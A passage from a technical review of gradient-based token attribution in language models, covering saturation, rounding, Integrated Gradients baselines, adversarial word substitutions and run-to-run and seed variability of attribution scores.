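They also found that a component can be underrated when its effects nearly cancel, even without flat regions. A component can raise the output directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% changes the total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the correct value. Near-cancellation makes a score both small and sensitive to error, so a tiny score does not prove saturation.

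Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of these gradient errors in five model families, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For neurons in feed-forward layers, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the gradient with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than those of the uncorrected gradient. A flat activation function is therefore a poor guide to which estimates will fail. This is compatible with the result for queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax. Both studies concern internal components. Looking for individual saturated units seems even less likely to identify bad estimates for input tokens, because the entire network is downstream of them.

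### Tiny scores and rounding

People often divide an attribution by its largest score before displaying it. This is harmless if the scores and their errors have shrunk together, but not if the errors have stayed the same size while the scores shrank. An error of 0.0005 is negligible next to a logit score of 4, but it is almost 40% of a probability score of 0.0013.

Rounding can produce such errors when the model is nearly certain. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so it stores a probability of 0.999 as exactly 1. The backward pass for log p(y) multiplies the gradient of the target's logit by 1 − p(y), which is then 0 instead of 0.001. The rivals' small probabilities stay nearly accurate because the format represents small numbers with good relative precision. In the "barking" example, only the rivals' terms remain, so the score for "dog" changes from 0.0020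 to −0.0020 and the score for "stop" from 0.0015 to −0.0005, which gives both the wrong sign. Computing the last softmax in 32-bit precision or taking the gradient from the logits prevents this.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) to deal with flat regions. Instead of taking the gradient at the input x alone, it averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to x, and then takes the dot product with each token's total change:

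IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢS(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to token i's embedding, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

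The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Adding all the tokens' scores gives the integral of the total slope along the path, which is the change in S from one end to the other. In the two-token example, the probability rises from 0.5 at the zero baseline to 0.9997, so the scores must add up to 0.4997, and by symmetry each token gets half.

Most of the IG score comes from near the baseline. Before averaging, each token's contribution is 1 at α = 0, 0.07 halfway along the path and 0.0013 at the real input. Half of the final score has accumulated by α = 0.14, where the embeddings are a seventh of their normal length. IG gets past the flat region by using gradients at inputs far from the text it is meant to explain. It also doesn't change the ranking here. If the tokens add 5 and 3 to the logit, they share the total 5 to 3, as they do with the plain gradient.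 IG changes rankings only when the logit itself is a nonlinear function of the embeddings, as it is in any real language model.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral, and 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. In the two-token example, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.15 with 5 steps, 0.225 with 20 and 0.245 with 100. The exact value is 0.25. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step would give 0.25 with only 5 steps, so the summation rule can matter as much as the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues used 5 steps for their language models. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′). This check is useful, but it can miss errors because those for different tokens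 can cancel in the total.

The output can also be flat along the whole path. In S = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), the second token suppresses the first. At the input (1, 1), and everywhere on the line to it from (0, 0), the output and its gradient are 0. IG therefore gives both tokens 0, even though removing the second token would raise the output to 0.5. These attributions satisfy completeness exactly but miss the second token's suppressing effect.

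### The baseline and the path

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a word with no importance. Bastings and colleagues tried three baselines in their test with planted shortcuts: all-zero embeddings, the padding token used to fill short inputs, and the [MASK] token, which BERT learned to treat as a gap during pretraining. The table gives the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, with the average and range over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

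| Method and output score | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 98% | 87–100% |
| Gradient×Input | 44% | 29–59% |
| IG, zero baseline, logit or probability | 44% | 29–59% |
| IG, [MASK] baseline, logit | 65% | 47–99% |
| IG, [MASK] baseline, probability, 100 steps | 43% | 27–80% |
| IG, padding baseline, logit | 36% | 14–79% |
| IG, padding baseline, probability | 27% | 10–81% |

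Changing the baseline or the output score can shift the results by more than 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly mattered, except for one type of shortcut with the [MASK] baseline and probabilities, so numerical accuracy was generally not the limiting factor. For the LSTM in the same study, IG on logits found at least 67% of the shortcuts with every baseline, and the averages were all between 82% and 88%.

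With the zero baseline, IG's results for BERT are identical to those of Gradient×Input in all nine cases. This may be because BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer, which undoes much of the effect of shrinking them, so integrating from zero adds little. The gap between logits and probabilities, which doesn't appear with plain gradients in these two-class models, has a clearer cause. IG on the probability weights each point of the path by p(1 − p), which emphasises the part where the classifier is undecided, while IG on the logit doesn't. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for path methods because the model's outputs don't determine its logits, but logits worked much better for BERT with the [MASK] baseline.

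The L2 norm of the gradient does not correct for saturation, yet it beat every version of IG. The classifiers got almost every shortcut example right, so they were probably very confident and their gradients were probably tiny. The norm still identified the shortcuts because shrinking every token's gradient by the same factor does not change the ranking.

Results for newer models are mixed. Liu and colleagues compared IG from a zero baseline with a version of Gradient×Input on two datasets, using six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Gradient×Input was clearly better in six of the twelve comparisons, the two were about equal in five, and IG was better in one. They removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, which should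 have favoured IG because its baseline is also zero. When they used padding tokens instead, the differences for the Gemma models almost disappeared. Gradient×Input kept a wide lead for LLaMA-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, with an average drop of 1.32 on the dataset of narrative passages, compared with 0.77 for IG.

They traced the problem to the start of the path. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, which attract attention in many language models regardless of their content. In their example about political leanings, IG attributed so much to these tokens that "Columbia", the word that pointed to "liberal", no longer stood out. Normalisation layers would be expected to produce large gradients near zero, because their slope grows as the vectors get shorter.

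Another approach is to choose a path that suits text better. Sanyal and Ren's *Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through points near the embeddings of real words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at any position, and takes [MASK] as the baseline. According to the paper, this model learns that [MASK] means "no information here", whereas a model trained only to predict the next token never learns to treat zeros or padding that way. [MASK] is a better-founded baseline, but training covers only the two ends of the path, so an embedding halfway between [MASK] and "dog" is still an input the model has never seen.

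Mathematics alone doesn't determine which path is right. Let S = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). A straight line gives each token an attribution of 1/2. Raising x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1, since changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally, which is a good reason to prefer it without other information. But as Sarpong and Commey note, such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. They don't show that a language model behaves normally at the points along the path.

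### How much of the instability comes from saturation

There is good evidence that saturation hides important tokens. The effect follows from simple arithmetic, and the Pythia experiments show it in a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Saturation's role in instability is much less certain. In a truly flat region, the gradient is close to zero throughout, so neighbouring inputs receive the same misleading scores, and an attribution can be stable because it misses the same token every time. Rankings become unstable when tokens are saturated to different degrees and those degrees change, or when the candidates for the next token change order.

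Rival tokens changing places can't explain all the instability in rankings. A sentiment classifier that chooses between "positive" and "negative" has only one rival, but in Zafar and colleagues' example, two such classifiers trained from different seeds still shared only two of their top six tokens. Saturated units inside the network might have contributed, but so might sharp curvature or a real difference in which words the two models relied on.

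IG should be less sensitive to rivals than the plain gradient of a log-probability. The factor 1 − p(y) gives little weight to points on the path where the model is already certain, so a change in the order of the rivals near the real input has little effect on the total. The comparisons with planted shortcuts and removed tokens don't test this, because they measure faithfulness on one input at a time. They also can't separate the benefit of crossing a flat region from the harm done by an unnatural baseline. In models whose gradients are steep near zero, avoiding saturation at one end of the path can mean relying on distorted gradients at the other.

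## How much scores change when the input changes slightly

Curvature and saturation can give two similar texts very different attributions. To measure how large this difference can be, researchers replace a few words with near-synonyms, keep only the pairs of texts that receive the same prediction, and compare the scores. The main studies of this kind date from 2022 and use text classifiers with little more than 100 million parameters. They mostly report the largest change a search could find, which may be much larger than the typical change when a writer chooses a different word.

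### The worst replacement a search can find

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) trained six kinds of classifier on five datasets of news articles and reviews. Three were small convolutional or recurrent networks, and three were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with 109 to 125 million parameters. They scored each word with the vanilla gradient (summing the absolute values of its entries), IG and attention weights. They then replaced up to 40% of the words, searching for replacements that kept the predicted class but changed the attribution as much as possible.

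In one news item about Romania offering the US military a base, "Rumsfeld" became "Clinton", "location" became "places" and "Romania" became "Rumania". The classifier's probability for "world news" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the IG scores before and after had a Pearson correlation of −0.07. On every dataset, model and attribution method, the substitutions found by the search lowered the correlation much more than random synonyms did. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others under the vanilla gradient or IG. Attention weights in the transformers seemed more stable.

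Most pairs of original and altered texts had a similarity above 0.7, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. This is a loose standard, since the most frequent replacements included "tar" for "oil", "wicked" for "bad" and "humorist" for "comedy", and a reader would notice many of these.

The same group's second paper, by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, takes the size of the edit into account. It divides the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

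k = ((1 − r) / 2) / (1 − s)

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the two attributions, and s is the similarity of the two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher k means a less stable attribution. For the short review "press the delete key", the earlier search produced "newspaper the delete key", with r = 0.6 and s = 0.8, so k is about 1. A new search, which favoured words that fit the context, produced "hit the delete key", an edit that few readers would object to. It has r = −0.05 and s = 0.98, so k is about 26.

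However, the correlation is unreliable for such a short text. With only five tokens (counting the full stop), two unrelated sets of scores would often correlate at 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. The ratio is also very sensitive to the similarity measure when the edit is small. If r = 0, raising s from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles k from 25 to 50. High similarity also doesn't guarantee the same meaning. In a report on American football, "Ben vs. the streak" became "Ben vs. the Steelers", which sets a quarterback against his own team. The similarity was 0.97, but the correlation between the attributions was only 0.02.

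When sentence encoders measured similarity, the new search raised k by 30% to 50% for most combinations of model and method, averaged over different shares of replaced words. Published worst cases are therefore lower bounds on how much attributions can change, because a better search may find a larger change.

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda et al., 2022) compared four kinds of edit to 872 film-review sentences, generally allowing changes to at most 30% of the words. The attributions came from integrated gradients (IG) applied to a RoBERTa-base classifier. An edit counted as a success if the predicted label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the edit fell below a threshold (0.6 for misspellings, 0.5 for deletions).

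| Edit | Words changed, on average | Change in meaning | Sentences whose attribution shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 8.5% | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 5.6% | 67.1% |
| Different inflection | 2.0 | 1.3% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 5.0% | 32.1% |

The misspellings targeted the highest-scoring word, so the 86% isn't the rate for ordinary typos. They also make it hard to say what the right attribution is. When "astounding" becomes "astoumding", a tokenizer will probably split it into unfamiliar fragments, and the model may no longer recognise the praise, in which case the word's score should fall. Changing a word's inflection is a more informative test because it barely alters the meaning, and the search still found a large shift in about two sentences out of five.

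### What to expect from an ordinary edit

A search through many edits can find one that causes a large shift in the attribution even when such edits are rare. In one of Ivankay and colleagues' datasets, the average news item has 45 words. With 15 possible replacements for each word, the number they considered, an item of that length has 675 possible single-word edits. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of causing a large shift, a search through all 675 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that did.

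The deletion results show such a gap on real sentences. When Atmakuri and colleagues removed only the lowest-scoring word, the attribution shifted past the threshold in 7% of sentences. Removing two low-scoring words raised the rate to 9% (65 of 755), and searching over deletions raised it to 32%. The rate for a random deletion is probably higher than 7%, since removing the least important word should disturb the scores least.

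In Ivankay and colleagues' first paper, word replacements found using one model or attribution method often lowered the correlations for others as well. With about 10% of the words replaced, some of these transferred replacements lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random synonyms did. This makes it less likely that each bad case depends on a peculiarity of one trained network.

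Whether the worst-case or the average change matters more depends on who chooses the words. An auditor explaining a loan classifier's decisions might receive documents from applicants who want to hide what the decision depends on, so the auditor needs the worst case. A developer reading explanations of ordinary customer reviews has more use for the average change under random rewording. The searches show that a single attribution isn't guaranteed to stay the same when someone rephrases the text, but they don't show that most attributions would change.

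### Paraphrases and small additions in newer models

Some recent studies test small edits on decoder models, which write text one token at a time, but they use attribution methods that don't rely on gradients. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) estimates which prompt tokens matter from how altering the prompt changes the output. For ten prompts per model, the researchers added one token at the end and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their tokens.

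Ten prompts are too few to rank models. The comparison also needs a rerun on the unchanged prompt, because random sampling in the method could cause part of the difference.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, paraphrased, duplicated or reordered parts of a prompt for GPT-2, a model from 2019, while keeping its answer fixed. They scored whole blocks of the prompt, such as a retrieved passage or the question, instead of single tokens. The Spearman correlation between block rankings before and after the edits was 0.81 for rankings based on removing each block, 0.68 for rankings based on attention, and 0.31 for the researchers' own method, which gives a block credit only for information that the other blocks don't supply. They say the low figure is intended, because their method moves credit away from repeated text.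 This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a change in the scores isn't always a fault.

Paraphrasing also lowers stability in smaller encoders. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) used SHAP, a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP. On the test set of short film reviews, paraphrasing lowered the stability score from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT (14%) and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa (10%). These declines are much smaller than the changes in the cases found by search, although the measure is different.

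These figures can't be used to estimate how much vanilla gradient or Gradient×Input scores change, and neither can the results of Pramanik and colleagues' active-to-passive test, which used scores based on curvature.

### One relevant sentence in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested gradient scores on larger decoders. They hid one sentence containing an invented password in a long, unrelated text, then ended the prompt by asking for the password. After checking that the model's answer was correct, they calculated the share of total attribution that went to the relevant parts: the instructions at the start, the sentence with the password and the question.

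The tests used inputs of 500 to 4,000 tokens on LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Even at the shortest length, every method tested gave more than half of the total score to irrelevant text. The table shows the share given to the relevant parts for inputs of 1,000 tokens or more. The last column shows the share a method would get by scoring every token equally.

| Length in tokens | Gradient norm | Gradient×Input | Equal scores |
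|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 8.2% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 3,000 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

At 4,000 tokens, Gradient×Input did slightly worse than scoring every part of the input equally. Results were similarly poor for two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. At 10,000 tokens, both gradient methods gave the relevant parts less than 2% of the total score in each model.

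Much of the decline with length occurs, though, because the relevant parts stay at about 75 tokens while the rest of the text grows. Even if a method gave each relevant token ten times the score of an irrelevant one, the relevant tokens' share of the total score would fall from 45% at 1,000 tokens to 16% at 4,000. The bigger problem is that scores differ little between relevant and irrelevant tokens. Based on the figures in the table, the gradient norm of an average relevant token was only 1.2 to 2.3 times that of an average irrelevant one. For Gradient×Input, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

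The total also doesn't show how the tokens rank. The password could have the highest score in the whole text even if thousands of small scores elsewhere make up most of the total. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking by removing the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and having models answer multiple-choice questions about what remained. With the gradient norm, Qwen3-14B scored 80.5% after a tenth of the tokens were removed and 79.6% after half were removed. With the equal-score baseline, accuracy after removing half was only 45.5%. So the gradient norm can be useful for finding text that is safe to ignore, even when most of its total falls on such text.

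The password test is more direct evidence of misplaced importance than a synonym test. After a synonym swap, nobody knows which of the two attributions is right, or whether both are. In the password test, the answer can come from only one sentence, so a single attribution is enough to reveal an error. But the test doesn't measure stability, because it doesn't compare two attributions. Adding unrelated text also isn't a small change to the input, even if the question and answer stay the same.

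### When a changed attribution may be correct

The main objection to synonym tests is that they assume a model reasons similarly on similar inputs, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. If the reasoning changes, a faithful attribution should change too. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With two classes, a model that reasoned at random would still give the same label half the time.

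In one experiment, researchers built a two-stage classifier to show that small edits can change which words a prediction depends on, even when the label stays the same. The first stage picks about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the second sees only those words, so the selection shows what the prediction can depend on without any attribution method. The researchers then replaced words with synonyms and searched for edits that kept the label but changed the selection. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the classifier picked none of the same words as before, even counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

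This objection is hard to answer if a synonym test holds only the label fixed. But the experiment also searches for the worst case, and a classifier that has to discard four-fifths of its input may switch more abruptly than one that can combine evidence from every word. If a sentence contains two equally good words of praise, a small edit could make the first classifier switch from one to the other, while an ordinary classifier might use both before and after the edit. The experiment shows that the objection can be right, but it doesn't measure how often the objection is right for an ordinary BERT or a large decoder.

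Small edits to the input can change what a language model writes. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited 300 Wikipedia passages and compared what GPT-2 wrote after the original and edited versions. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms changed the output by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding keyboard typos to 5% of the characters changed it by 0.51. Typos at that rate would affect nearly a quarter of five-letter words, so they probably altered more words than the synonym replacements did. The researchers also found that changes in the output don't fully reflect changes in the model's internal activations.

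Rewording a question can even change a model's answer. *perturber* (2026) lists twelve science questions for which a rewording made a model choose the wrong option, although a separate model rated each pair of wordings equivalent. In one case, the answer changed from "Water changes to a gas as it boils" to "Liquid water holds its shape". These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. If a harmless rewording can change the answer, it can presumably also change how a model reaches its answer when the answer stays the same.

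Ivankay and colleagues argue that a doctor would neither understand nor trust a system that gave very different explanations for seemingly identical records. That is a fair complaint about the system as a whole, whatever the reason for the change, but it doesn't show that the attribution method is at fault. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy. If the model really switches from relying on one symptom to relying on another when a word changes, a smoother explanation would hide a defect that the doctor ought to know about.

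Sengupta and colleagues in effect answer this by definition, keeping the output fixed and counting any remaining change in the attribution as instability of the explanation. Ju and colleagues' classifier is a counterexample, because its output stayed fixed while the words it used changed. Duplicating a passage raises the same problem. Removing the only copy may change the answer, but when there are two, either is enough, so duplication changes the importance of each copy without changing the answer.

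### Controls that could separate the two cases

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to isolate the effect of the attribution method by adding noise to a model's output probabilities and, separately, to its word embeddings. They tested LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, all of which fit scores to a model's outputs on altered texts, on convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers. The rankings changed more as the embedding noise increased, but barely changed when output noise reduced accuracy by a similar amount. They concluded that the model was probably the main source of unstable explanations.

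The experiment may not support that conclusion. Its formula adds one noise value per class and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If every altered copy of a text receives the same noise values, all the outputs for a class shift and stretch in the same way, and a method that fits a linear formula to them will normally keep the same ranking. The stability would then follow from the arithmetic. The control would be equally uninformative for gradients, since adding a constant to an output doesn't change its derivative.

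A more useful control is to check the edit first. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to wording, requires that an edit neither change the correct answer nor remove information needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit type. For the riskiest types, such as typos and merged words, three people also labelled 35 examples each time. These checks would catch "Ben vs. the Steelers", but they only cover what the text means to a reader and don't show how the model uses it.

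The next step would be to hold more of the output fixed than just the label. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions and using models trained to resist adversarial edits. For a decoder, a researcher could also require similar probabilities for all the likely next tokens. This is much stricter than requiring the same choice between two classes, though two different computations can still produce the same probabilities.

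Deleting words from both texts tests the attributions. Suppose "gorgeous" has the top score in "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical", but replacing it with "resplendent" moves the top score to "high-spirited". If deleting "gorgeous" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.4 and deleting "resplendent" lowers it by only 0.02, the model depends less on "resplendent" than on "gorgeous", and the changed attribution is probably right. If both deletions lower the probability by 0.4, the second attribution gives an important word too low a score.

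The outcome can depend on how the words are removed. Ju and colleagues could make any of three attribution methods come out best on the same BERT classifier by switching between deleting words, replacing them with plausible alternatives, and padding. An explanation for a change would be more convincing if it held under several kinds of removal.

The cleanest control is a task where the researcher knows what the answer depends on. In the password test, a researcher could rephrase the unrelated text and leave the sentence with the password unchanged. The answer would still have to come from that sentence, so a large drop in its score would be hard to explain by a change in what the model relied on. Planted shortcuts allow the same check for classifiers, as long as the model still follows the shortcut after the surrounding words change. With Ju and colleagues' two-stage design, a researcher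 could compare second-stage attributions only on pairs of texts where the first stage picked the same words. The second stage would then have the same evidence for both texts, though it could still combine the words differently.

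## How much scores change between runs and between retrained models

When a small edit to the text changes an attribution, it's often unclear whether the model now relies on different words. If the attribution changes between two runs on the same model and text, the difference must come from the method or the arithmetic. Differences between retrained models are harder to interpret, because two models can make nearly the same predictions while relying on different words.

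### Random draws and rounding

SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP use random sampling, so their scores can change between runs. SmoothGrad's random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of noisy copies. Fixing the seed makes the scores repeat exactly but doesn't remove the error. Someone who always uses seed 0 won't notice if seed 1 ranks a different word first. Rerunning with a few different seeds shows how large the error is.

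The vanilla gradient involves no random draws, but rounding can still change it, because a sum can depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. In that format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again.

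Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can depend on the chip and on the batch size (the number of texts processed together). According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated matrix multiplications on one device typically give identical results, but different chip generations may add in different orders.

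The backward pass, which computes the gradients, can be less repeatable. *DASH* (2026) describes the cause in FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention. Several parts of the chip each compute a share of the gradient for a query and add it to a common total, usually in whatever order they finish. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that attention code of this kind reproduced its gradients bit for bit on at most 8% of the input shapes tested. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 have modes that fix the order, but they take 24% and 19% longer. Both papers are about training, but an attribution can use the same backward pass, so a vanilla gradient may differ in its last digits between two runs on the same machine.

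It's less clear how large these differences are. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how rounding affects activations, the vectors passed between layers, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, depending on the model. In float16, which has three more bits of precision, the change was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit precision, at least 99.9% of the Llama and Qwen activations were identical to the last bit. The noise hardly grew with depth.

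Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for token attributions. If gradients were also off by 1%, the L2 norm of a token's gradient would change by at most 1%, and two tokens could swap ranks only if their norms were within about 2% of each other.

Gradient×Input is more sensitive to errors in the gradient because it equals ‖g‖‖x‖ cos θ, and cos θ can be small. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. At that cosine, a 1% error in the worst direction would shift the score by 0.01‖g‖‖x‖, more than half its value. But Khatri found no systematic direction in the noise, and a 1% error in a random direction would typically shift the score by only about 0.01 × 0.016 × ‖g‖‖x‖, or 1% of its value.

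Rounding should therefore mostly reorder tokens whose scores nearly tie. Khatri saw something similar when ranking texts by how close their activations were. In bfloat16, a text's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap of 0.95. The main exception for token scores is a prediction with probability near 1, where rounding in the last softmax can give scores the wrong sign.

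Rounding is a much bigger problem for slopes estimated by nudging the input. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) nudged the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B by tiny amounts, using 32-bit precision. Most nudges didn't change the model's final vector, but a few made it jump. Dividing those jumps by the tiny nudge sizes gave huge slopes, so the average slope was in the millions while the median was zero. With nudges of size 10⁻¹⁰, the response hardly depended on their direction, whereas with nudges of size 0.1 it broadly followed the model's derivatives.

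Backpropagation avoids this problem because it applies derivative formulas layer by layer and never divides by a small step. The result mainly matters to people who check a gradient by changing an embedding slightly, because if the change is too small, the measured difference in output reflects rounding error rather than the model's behavior.

Compressing a model by storing its weights in 4 or 8 bits produces a new model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) used attribution to find salient neurons in compressed models and their 16-bit originals. Among smaller models, the originals had fewer salient neurons than the compressed versions, but among larger models they had more.

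### When a rerun explains a different word

Rounding can have a larger effect by changing the text that the model writes, even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, and zero in 32-bit precision.

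In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. An attribution for the model's next word would explain "know" in the first case and "have" in the second, so the two lists of scores could differ a great deal even if both were perfectly accurate.

In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. By the 20th token, the two runs had diverged for 25% of texts. In 32-bit precision, none of the 5,610 texts per model diverged.

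Random sampling from the model's probabilities makes different answers even more likely. To compare attributions fairly, a researcher can save the answer from the first run, feed the same tokens to the model in the second, and compute attributions for their probabilities in both runs. Some differences will remain, because token probabilities can vary between runs even when the text stays the same, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found. To reduce this variation, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but doing all the calculations in 32 bits. This should make gradients more stable too, although they tested it only on generated text.

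Rounding differences that are small in a finished model can matter much more during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. Two training runs with the same seed can therefore produce different models if the hardware adds numbers in a different order.

### Retraining with another seed

The first studies of how random seeds affect explanations of text models used small networks. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent classifiers with ten seeds each on datasets that included film reviews, tweets and hospital notes. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. The patterns were similar for gradients, attention weights and LIME. Averaging the models' weights over the course of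 training made the explanations more consistent.

Zafar and colleagues tested the pretrained transformers BERT and RoBERTa, along with DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, two smaller models trained to imitate them. The usual versions of these encoders have about 66 to 125 million parameters. The four datasets contained financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and short biographies labelled by profession. The researchers added two classification layers on top of each encoder, and the starting weights of these layers depended on the seed.

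Training also adjusted the last two layers of the encoder or left the whole encoder unchanged, depending on which setting worked best. The two models in a pair therefore shared most of their weights.

The "untrained" model, included for comparison, is the first trained model with new random weights in its added layers. The comparisons use attributions for 1,000 test texts per dataset and include only texts for which the two models predicted the same class. The table shows Jaccard@25%, averaged over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, with the range in brackets. Two random rankings would score about 0.15.

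| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, L2 norm | 0.68 (0.47–0.81) | 0.69 (0.60–0.79) |
| SmoothGrad, L2 norm | 0.67 (0.45–0.81) | 0.64 (0.44–0.75) |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.56 (0.35–0.82) | 0.50 (0.37–0.75) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 (0.50–0.75) | 0.29 (0.14–0.85) |

In a 20-token sentence, the top quarter has five tokens, and two lists that share four of them have an overlap of 0.67. This is close to the average for the vanilla gradient, so the sentence about a "suspense yarn", with an overlap of 0.20, was an unusually bad case. For "an infectious cultural fable with a tasty balance of family drama and frenetic comedy", both models had the same top five tokens: "infectious", "cultural", "fable", "balance" and "an".

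The overlap between trained models also seemed to depend on the encoder. Averaged over the four datasets, the vanilla gradient's overlap was 0.77 for DistilBERT, 0.69 for BERT and DistilRoBERTa, and 0.56 for RoBERTa. For Integrated Gradients, it ranged from 0.40 for RoBERTa to 0.74 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa have half as many layers as the originals, which may increase the overlap, but one pair of models per combination of encoder and dataset is too few to be sure.

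The second column looks worse for gradients. A trained model's scores had as much in common with an untrained model's as with another trained model's, although the untrained models often performed no better than guessing. However, the untrained model kept the first model's encoder, including any layers adjusted in training, while the second trained model had adjusted its own copy. The untrained model's encoder was therefore at least as close to the first model's as the second trained model's was.

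The chain rule suggests why this matters so much for gradient norms. If Jᵢ is the derivative of the encoder's output with respect to token i, and h is the derivative of the class score with respect to that output, then

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀh.

New random weights in the added layers change h but not Jᵢ. If the entries of h are random, independent and equally variable, the average of ‖gᵢ‖² is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ. A token that strongly affects the encoder's output will then tend to have a large gradient norm, whatever task the added layers perform. KernelSHAP's scores are signed, and random added layers scramble which tokens count for or against a class, which may partly explain why its overlap fell to 0.29.

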